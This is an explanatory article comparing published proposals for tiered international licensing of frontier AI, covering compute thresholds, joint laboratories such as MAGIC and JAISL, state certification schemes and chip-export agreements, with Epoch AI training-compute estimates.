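# Published blueprints for multi-tier international licensing of frontier AI

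## What a tiered licensing blueprint is, and which ones exist

A tiered licensing blueprint is a draft for an international regime in which the restrictions on building and operating an AI system depend on how powerful it is. Small systems need no licence. More powerful ones need a licence, which an authority grants before work starts and can withdraw if the developer breaks its conditions. Many drafts forbid development of the most powerful systems or reserve it for a single internationally run laboratory. Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have written such drafts since 2023, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None is in force, and no developer needs an international licence to train a model.

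States license reactors and medicines on their own, and could do the same with AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives researchers' reasons for going beyond national regulation. AI chips come from a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably take several states. The harms of AI also cross borders. And a state that regulates alone may fear losing ground to one that doesn't, which tempts both to neglect safety. Existing international efforts, such as the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, do little to address these problems because many of them rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to the same review.

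### Four choices in every draft

A drafter first has to choose what the rules classify. Most drafts classify models or the training runs that produce them. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, ranks systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, attaches licences and prohibitions to activities. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China, classifies data centres. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors classifies states. Under it, an international body certifies a country's rules, and the country supervises its own companies. The choice determines what inspectors have to look for. A large data centre is easier to find than a training run, but finding it doesn't show inspectors what is running inside.

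Blueprints differ in how many thresholds separate their tiers. Scholefield and colleagues found that some drafts have only one threshold, with one set of requirements above it. Others add a second, above which only a joint laboratory may work. Andrea Miotti and co-authors proposed a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Consortium, or MAGIC, for this role in 2023. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) includes a similar laboratory, as does the framework convention that Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors drafted in 2024. TAISC and the framework convention also set a third threshold that nobody may cross, though the convention's ban would be lifted once adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

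The drafter must also specify what each tier requires. Duties range from notifying the authorities, through audits and security rules, to making a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, break that claim into smaller ones, and support each with test results.

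A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which not everyone supports. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Righetti, who looks for tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, with Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". An ambiguous result would stop the work under Miotti and Wasil's approach but not under Righetti's. Such results are common. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help anyone make a weapon, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

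Finally, someone has to grant or refuse permission, which could be a national regulator or a new international agency. Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would give the power to pause development to a network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test models.

### How drafters measure a training run

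Most of the thresholds are set in terms of compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

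Laws can set thresholds for training compute or for the performance of computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. Developers had to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim 2024) points out that a separate reporting rule covered computing clusters above a certain performance.

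During training, a computer processes a vast amount of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer but continues for as long as people use the model. A training threshold doesn't count inference compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to count it, and about whether to count the refinement that developers do after the main training run.

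In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, knew of 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The table includes a few of these, adds two smaller models, and ends with Grok 4, which Epoch AI described as the largest known training run in a summary that was still unchanged in September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
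|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0×10²⁴ | treated as known |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.9×10²⁴ | treated as known |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10²⁵ | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10²⁵ | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10²⁵ | low precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10²⁶ | high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5×10²⁶ | "significant uncertainty" |

A large cluster can get through these amounts of computation quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips. Dividing the run's 5×10²⁶ FLOP by that time gives about 5.6×10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish the whole run in a little over 100 days. They would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about two days and GPT-4's total during the fifth day.

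The figures are rough. Epoch AI bases its Grok 4 estimate on vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok-3, yet the two totals in the table, which come from different Epoch pages, are almost equal. Where a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6×10²⁴, more than four times the true value. An error of that size is tolerable in a research database but would be a serious problem for an authority deciding whether a company had broken a treaty, so a licensing regime would need access to developers' own records.

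Searches in October 2026 found no published estimate of training compute for any of that year's closed frontier models, though one may exist. The closest thing to a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, is a chip count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling this the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. That count can't be converted to FLOP without the length of the run and the speed at which the chips worked.

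### Why compute, and where it misleads

A licensing authority has to decide before training starts, so it needs a measure that is available before the model exists, which rules out benchmark scores. Heim explains that compute can be used because companies plan their large runs carefully and can calculate the total in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. Outsiders can also check it, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer buys without seeing the model. A compute threshold also spares small developers if it is set high enough. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which few organisations can spend.

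Compute is a useful basis for thresholds because it is linked to what a model can do. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute perform better, a pattern they call scaling laws. Heim adds that a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which poses less of the risk the threshold was meant to address.

But this regularity is empirical, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that the correlation between capability and the compute used in the main training phase has weakened. One cause is reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better by using more compute when they answer. Some individual models also depart from the pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI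 focused on post-training, the refinement that follows the main phase. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes a less reliable indicator of capability.

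Erben and colleagues call compute the best proxy available before deployment, and Heim largely agrees, but they have a limited use in mind for it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on an unnecessary evaluation. Several of the blueprints instead use compute as a cap, a threshold above which training or operation is forbidden, whatever an evaluation might have shown. A mistake then means banning a harmless model or allowing a dangerous one. The case for using compute as a filter is strong, but it doesn't justify caps without further argument.

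Other measures also have problems. The campaign group PauseAI includes a model's expected capabilities in its threshold, but admits that these are hard to predict. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text; lower values mean better predictions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to monitor AI catches up. Perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. However, the scores he published come from OpenAI's own evaluation set, and a treaty would need a test that every party trusts.

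### A binding threshold without a licence

The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold in binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, the company that provides such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025.

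None of them is a licence, because a company that crosses the threshold takes on duties but does not need anyone's approval before it trains a model. Under a licensing regime, crossing the threshold without permission would itself be an offence.

The Act also shows that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Epoch AI had counted 33 above the Act's threshold by mid-2025. Raising it to 10²⁶ would not help for long. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Act lets the Commission update the threshold. Most of the international drafts set lower thresholds than the Act, as Scholefield and colleagues observe, and would therefore cover many more models.

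### Which proposals count as blueprints

Calls for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, are older than most of the drafts and much less specific. The best known, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) by OpenAI's leaders, proposes an international authority over any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

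That is the outline of a two-tier scheme, and OpenAI presented it as initial thinking. It leaves most of the four choices open. The statement gives no value for the threshold and does not settle whether capability or compute should define it. It is also unclear whether the authority could refuse permission for a training run or would only supervise one already under way. A reader who had the details of a planned run could not work out what the developer would have to do.

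A blueprint, as the word is used here, has to make that possible at least in outline, but it need not contain numbers. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors, for example, draw their lines at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, which leaves a good deal to judgement, but they specify what happens on each side. The table lists the main drafts that qualify. One is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The agreement would halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

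| Blueprint and authors | Date | What it sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (Miotti and Wasil) | 2023 | Training runs |
| Multinational AGI Consortium, MAGIC (Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis) | 2023 | Training runs |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and co-authors) | 2023 | States |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, TAISC (Bilge) | by early 2025 | Training runs |
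| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (Cass-Beggs and co-authors) | 2024 | Models, by judged risk |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, for ControlAI) | 2024 | Activities |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 2025 | Systems, by autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | 2025 | Models, by compute and then by audit |
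| Draft agreement on superintelligence (MIRI) | 2025 | Training runs |
| Plan A, a US–China deal | 2026 | Data centres |

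## The drafts of 2023: compute thresholds, a global cap and one exempt laboratory

Several of the drafts that classify training runs date from 2023, and some were written with the AI Safety Summit in mind, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November that year. Most of them use two compute thresholds to divide training runs into three tiers. Runs below the lower threshold are unrestricted, those between the two are supervised, and those above the upper one are banned. The drafts differ over who is exempt from the ban and how the thresholds should change over time.

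### Inspectors who can pause a run

In a post on an internet forum, the researcher Dalrymple gave the most careful rules for measuring a training run against such thresholds. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) refers readers to the post and uses the same names for the two thresholds, the Frontier Threshold and the Horizon Threshold. Dalrymple wanted to reduce the risk of a "lab leak", an accident during a model's training, so the rules focus on the training run.

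Below the Frontier Threshold, developers can train a model without supervision. The model can be evaluated after the run, as long as its outputs have not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Above the threshold, inspectors from a state or an international body watch the run as it happens. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget, and can pause training if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Inspectors may have worked on frontier AI, but they must have no past or present conflict of interest with the organisation they inspect.

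Runs above the Horizon Threshold are forbidden by default. For an exception, a supermajority of an international board of experts must find the safety mechanisms adequate, and all parties to the rules must consent, so a single government could block any such run.

Dalrymple's draft is not yet a licensing scheme. It leaves licences out of scope, along with the registration of training plans, the tracking of chips and methods of verifying how large a run was. A developer in the middle tier can start work without permission and needs it only to resume after an inspector has intervened. The draft also sets no values for the thresholds, so a developer could not tell which tier a planned run would fall into.

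Dalrymple's method measures the size of the "compute graph", the full set of operations that produced a model, including those in its history. If a developer starts from an existing model, the compute that went into that model counts too. So does the compute behind any model that may have generated some of the training data, and so on back to before September 2021. Suppose a company spends 10²² FLOP refining Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Counting only the new run gives 10²² FLOP, while Dalrymple's method gives slightly more than 3.8×10²⁵. This prevents a developer from building a powerful model in several small steps and staying below the threshold at each one.

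The method would be hard to apply to data from the web, much of which now includes text written by chatbots. A developer who collects such text might have to count the compute used to train every one of those chatbots. A training run has no earlier compute to count if its weights start as random numbers and its data provably existed before September 2021. But few companies would want to sell the resulting model, because it would know nothing more recent.

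Dalrymple's rules also adjust for the precision of the arithmetic. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes each operation faster but less exact. The rules convert operations into "standard FLOP", counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2, an 8-bit one as 1.0 and a 4-bit one as 0.7. Dalrymple describes these weights as negotiable and would like to base them on evidence of how well models train in each format.

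Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on an explicit schedule, to prevent the sudden jump to much larger models that could occur if thresholds stayed fixed during a pause and then disappeared. When researchers find a way to train with less compute, the expert board could quickly lower the thresholds by vote.

### A treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Miotti and Wasil's Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence starts its Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and its Moratorium Threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. States must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the Moratorium Threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the thresholds must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards, such as information security, outside audits, predictions of dangerous capabilities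 and probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely a harmful failure is. Each state regulates its own developers and may be stricter than the treaty requires.

Another clause prohibits AGI and superintelligence regardless of compute. AGI here means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A state might therefore have to ban a system far below the cap, but the treaty does not specify a test for human-level performance or a body to judge it.

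The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no conversion rule like Dalrymple's. Developers often train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and could argue that those operations don't count. The treaty also doesn't explain how to treat a model built on top of another. A regulator would have to settle both points before applying the cap.

States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds and account for better algorithms. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance, research powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. It is unclear how states and the agency would share the power to set thresholds.

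Verification starts with states reporting the amount and location of their "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, in enough detail for others to check what declared sites are doing and to detect secret ones. The treaty doesn't specify how many chips make a large concentration. It commits states to negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators into their territory, but doesn't require them to let evaluators in. When the treaty took effect, states would therefore depend mostly on each other's reports.

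The low Danger Threshold makes this harder. "Advanced hardware" means powerful chips that can be used to build a system above that threshold. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a single H100 performs 10²¹ FLOP in about three weeks, and a chip one tenth as fast would need about seven months. The definition could therefore cover many chips outside the large data centres, and the middle tier's duties could apply to a university group with one server.

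States take on several other duties:

- They prepare plans for stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing a model from use, and test them regularly.
- They report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council.
- They protect whistleblowers and set up a hotline between national leaders.
- They require civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities.

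The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so it could begin without the United States or China. A state could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

### The laboratory above the cap

The treaty makes no exception to the cap. Its agency would research powerful systems, but nothing in the text allows it to train one above 10²⁴ FLOP. One reader of the draft welcomed this because an international laboratory could lose control of an AI as easily as a company. A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), would forbid development above the moratorium threshold everywhere except at a joint laboratory, MAGIC. Scholefield and colleagues credit Wasil as a co-author of this paper, although the current version lists Miotti alone.

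*Taking control* describes all three tiers, including the exemption, but gives a figure only for the cap. The treaty gives a figure for the danger threshold but has no exemption. Readers who want the complete scheme with figures must combine the two texts, which are not fully compatible because MAGIC could not start work above the cap until the parties had amended the treaty or lifted its Moratorium Threshold.

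Hausenloy and colleagues would give the laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. They think this is necessary because a model could become dangerous during training, before an outside auditor had a finished system to examine. Governments would order cloud providers to block training runs above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring because providers already track the size of their customers' runs. But the order would not cover companies that train models in their own data centres. For the longer term, they propose tracking AI chips and ending exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stay out or break the rules.

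MAGIC would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and their capabilities more predictable. Its first goal would be a system that matches existing capabilities and is provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable systems, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate design is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human-like processes to keep a system within known limits. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for such designs and that safer systems would probably be less capable for the same compute. They think the monopoly would make that sacrifice possible, because a company with competitors would lose out to rivals that refused to make it.

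MAGIC's facility would be cut off from the internet, researchers would work in separate compartments, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Staff would also sign agreements not to work on similar projects after leaving. These precautions are meant to prevent the theft or misuse of what MAGIC builds and the accidental leak of a powerful model. The laboratory's safety research could also be dangerous. If its scientists learned to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, a company could use the same technique to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. They acknowledge that concentrating research in one place could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative.

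All member states would share the benefits, which at first would mainly be scientific results from AI built for a specific task, such as finding a medical treatment. Membership would be open to every country, but the laboratory would be much more selective about its researchers. The paper doesn't address whether governments could be persuaded to accept any of this.

In Miotti's version MAGIC is also a regulator. It sets the thresholds and the acceptable level of risk, and certifies the national regulators who supervise companies between the thresholds. It also maintains a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models in an emergency. Governments would rehearse its use by, for example, taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. MAGIC would set the compute limit for everyone else and be the only institution allowed to exceed it. The paper has no equivalent to Dalrymple's ban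 on conflicts of interest among inspectors.

The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP is not well supported. Miotti points to forecasts that AGI could arrive within a few years, to an old estimate of when computers would match the human brain, and to GPT-4's high scores in professional exams. These are reasons to want a cap soon, but they don't favour 10²⁴ over, say, 10²³ or 10²⁵. The paper describes the figure as around the size of ChatGPT, yet Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whose exam scores it cites, is 21 times higher. A cap set too high could allow AGI to be built outside MAGIC, while one set too low would hold up harmless work. (The paper has "high" and "low" the wrong way round here.)

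### What a company must prove below the cap

A company that wants to train a model between the thresholds must give a regulator "affirmative evidence of safety" showing that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. Miotti contrasts this with responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities as the models grow and decide for themselves how to respond to the results. Under those policies, work continues until a test finds a danger. Miotti objects that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for them, so a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

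As examples of possible evidence, the paper suggests that a company could show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, or that getting around the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. At a minimum, governments should require compelling evidence that the model will not deceive people of its own accord.

Another suggestion comes from nuclear safety, where regulators set a numerical limit on risk. According to Miotti, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts at most a 0.1% increase in cancer rates near a reactor. The paper has no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AI model causes extinction.

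Miotti acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense, which is a serious difficulty for the middle tier. If regulators applied the standard strictly, they would have to refuse every application, and the real cap would be the danger threshold, which under the treaty's figures is a thousand times lower than the official cap. If they accepted weaker evidence, companies could continue, but the burden of proof would shift back towards the regulator. The treaty's standard is easier to meet, since a developer only has to show that it is following appropriate rules.

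*Taking control* also sets out a timetable. One major country would impose a national cap, then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after the British one. Most of the major AI powers would sign within the following six months. States that joined would get technical help from MAGIC, and those that refused would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. The deadline for signing passed in November 2024 without a treaty.

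### TAISC: a limit on the joint laboratory too

In October 2023, PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) called Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation a first attempt at a concrete blueprint. Scholefield and colleagues report that under the treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, up to a cap of 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP that applied to everyone. The laboratory would also study AI safety and the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

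Scholefield and colleagues also say that regulation begins at 10²³ FLOP. On these figures TAISC has three tiers but no licensed one, because a company that reaches 10²³ FLOP has to stop and has no regulator to apply to for a licence. This design avoids requiring evidence that nobody can produce, but it shuts companies out at a tenth of the compute Miotti would allow.

JAISL differs from MAGIC mainly in its upper limit. It could train models using only up to about as much compute as GPT-4 (2.1×10²⁵ FLOP). MAGIC could go as far as its researchers and world leaders thought safe, so its members would have to trust the judgement of those researchers and leaders.

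The table shows how much computing these thresholds represent, again using the chip speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Draft | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Duties for developers and users | 30 minutes |
| 10²³ | TAISC | Only JAISL may develop models | 2 days |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Banned for everyone | 3 weeks |
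| 10²⁴ | Miotti; Hausenloy and colleagues | Only MAGIC may develop models | 3 weeks |
| 2.5×10²⁵ | TAISC | Banned for everyone | 17 months |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours and 2.5×10²⁵ in about five days. An authority that learned of a run only after it began would have little time to stop it. For clusters of this size, a cap would have to rely on advance declarations or limits built into the hardware or cloud service.

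Bilge also led an open letter, published just before the summit, which called for a treaty along these lines. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, an expert on AI governance in China. The treaty would set compute thresholds, create a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and establish a commission to monitor compliance. It would also give people access to AI models within safe limits, to weaken the incentive to race. The letter gives no figures but calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower theirs for the same reason, and neither text includes a daily increase like Dalrymple's.

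The signatories may not all have had a cap in mind. According to PR Newswire, the thresholds are limits on the computation "that can be used to train any given model". But Bengio says in his accompanying statement that companies building frontier systems above some level of computation "should be demonstrably safe". A licence that required a demanding safety case would meet that standard, but TAISC has no such licence.

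## Schemes that divide oversight between states and an international body

In Miotti's version, MAGIC would be both regulator and laboratory. Other drafts give the international body a smaller role. National regulators oversee companies, and the international body deals mainly with states, checking that each one regulates as it promised, roughly as in aviation and shipping. These drafts set no global cap on the size of training runs. Larger runs attract more scrutiny, though size alone doesn't make them illegal.

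### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave each state's own regulator to supervise companies. One of the paper's main models is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Governments that want their airlines to fly there therefore have a strong reason to meet the standards.

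A state that wanted an AI certificate would have to require licences from its companies. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds and offer the figures only as examples:

- A licence for each model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training starts, the developer tells the regulator which data, hardware and training method it will use, and the developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator also controls what happens after release, for example by requiring protection against unauthorised copying of the model's weights, or parameters.
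- A licence for each company that trains models above some amount of compute, for which there is no example figure. The company has to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.
- A licence for each data centre with more than 1,000 high-end chips. The operator accounts for every such chip it buys, guards its customers' models against theft and reports customers who train frontier models. It must turn away unlicensed companies and projects.

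Companies would therefore need licences, and their own governments would issue them. The IAIO would license nobody.

The model threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level at which Miotti and Wasil's treaty bans training. A company planning a run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP would apply for a licence under this scheme, but the treaty would prohibit the run. Both proposals date from 2023.

The data-centre licence helps regulators catch companies that ignore the other two, but the example figures leave a gap. A data centre with 900 H100s, running at the chip speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. Its operator would need no licence and have no duty to report the run. Trager and colleagues foresee that a company could also split one run among several small clusters, and suggest that regulators look at how close together and how well connected the clusters are.

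The scheme covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues leave military AI for later because arms control is slow and private companies do most of the leading work. But a government could take a project out of the IAIO's reach by moving it into the defence ministry. National laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems made only for military or national-security purposes and that similar exemptions recur elsewhere. Governments often don't publish their military rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

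### A compliant state and a non-compliant one

A government that wants its AI companies to sell abroad passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. If it can't afford a regulator with the necessary expertise, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while its own authorities impose any penalties. The IAIO then checks that the law matches the international standards and that the state can enforce it. Once the state is certified, other certified states will admit its AI products. It has also met one condition for buying advanced chips, though exporting countries may still refuse for other reasons.

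If a neighbouring state has no licensing law or fails the audit, certified states would refuse its AI products. They would also refuse goods that third countries made with its AI, so a carmaker that used its software to design cars would lose export markets. They could stop selling it chips and models as well. The state could end these restrictions by fixing its regulation, and the IAIO would help. ICAO gave the Kyrgyz Republic similar help after a 2016 audit, when experts from several countries went there to train officials.

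In a stricter version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Trager and colleagues see this as a way around a common weakness of treaties. Each government loses something by punishing a violator, so each waits for the others to act. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, punishment happens by default, and governments would have to act to stop it. However, this version would be harder to launch and might collapse if one or two large markets left.

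Trager and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that states would respond to this pressure. They cite research which found that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims, and they point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This rise is evidence that governments will change their rules to keep access to markets, but it is weaker evidence that the rules work because, as Trager and colleagues concede, nobody can measure money laundering well.

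The restrictions would probably work better on chips than on software, because chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, while a model is a file that anyone can send over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with this. The restrictions would matter less to an uncertified state that already had enough chips and wanted AI mainly for its own use.

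### From national approval to a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with national regulators but proposes an international agency that can inspect companies and data centres directly. The plan has four institutions, which governments could build up over years or decades. Cooperation with each institution brings some form of access, usually to advanced chips.

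National regulation comes first. It would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that would rise over time, and it would tighten in four phases:

1. Developers notify the government before a large run. Later they submit a risk assessment, possibly in the form of a safety case, and eventually they may need the regulator's approval to start.
2. Developers protect their models against theft. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached the third, which is likely to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Protection against hostile states would take the fourth or fifth.
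3. Large data centres report how customers use their chips, so that nobody can carry out a big run in secret. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. Inspectors might visit later on.
4. Developers share the results of safety tests. In time, regulators could block a release until the developer had run more tests or added safeguards.

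The national regulator would grant approval to start a training run and to release a model. Both approvals would be licences in effect, though not in name. Only companies that cooperated could build up the large stock of chips that frontier training requires.

This regime works only if the most capable models also use the most compute, as Belfield acknowledges. GPT-5 is already an exception. Belfield expected models of that generation to use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but by Epoch AI's estimates GPT-5 used less than 6.4×10²⁵, so the regime would have let OpenAI train it without notifying anyone. The model would still have gone through tests before release, because the scheme requires them for smaller runs too.

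An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the technology's benefits. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also use as auditors. At first the agency would only compare what companies publish with what they have promised. It would later add remote checks on chips, and finally data-centre inspections. The agency would monitor companies and clusters directly, whereas the IAIO would monitor jurisdictions and look at companies mainly when a state asked it to. Belfield calls this difference a matter of degree.

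Trager and colleagues have two worries about copying the IAEA. International inspectors at the leading companies would learn valuable secrets, and the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics slow the response. Belfield tries to protect companies' secrets by limiting inspections to the largest clusters and suggesting that inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Such a visit would reveal little about how a company builds its models, but also little about whether they are safe, so the agency would still depend on evaluations by others.

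Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without the agency's approval. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. A few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the chip supply chain, and new generations of chips quickly make a stockpile obsolete. The restriction would not affect ordinary electronics, since the restricted chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

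To enforce it, members would first give each chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Random audits of sellers would come next, then features built into the chips themselves. For example, the time a chip takes to answer a signal can show whether it is in the right part of the world. Another feature would slow or stop a chip unless its permission to run was regularly renewed.

Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into training with less compute. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might too, though Belfield argues that American export controls already deny it advanced chips and that the agreement would give it a way to regain access. It is hard to see how China could use that route, since it would need approval from an agency that Belfield expects to consist of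 American allies, without China.

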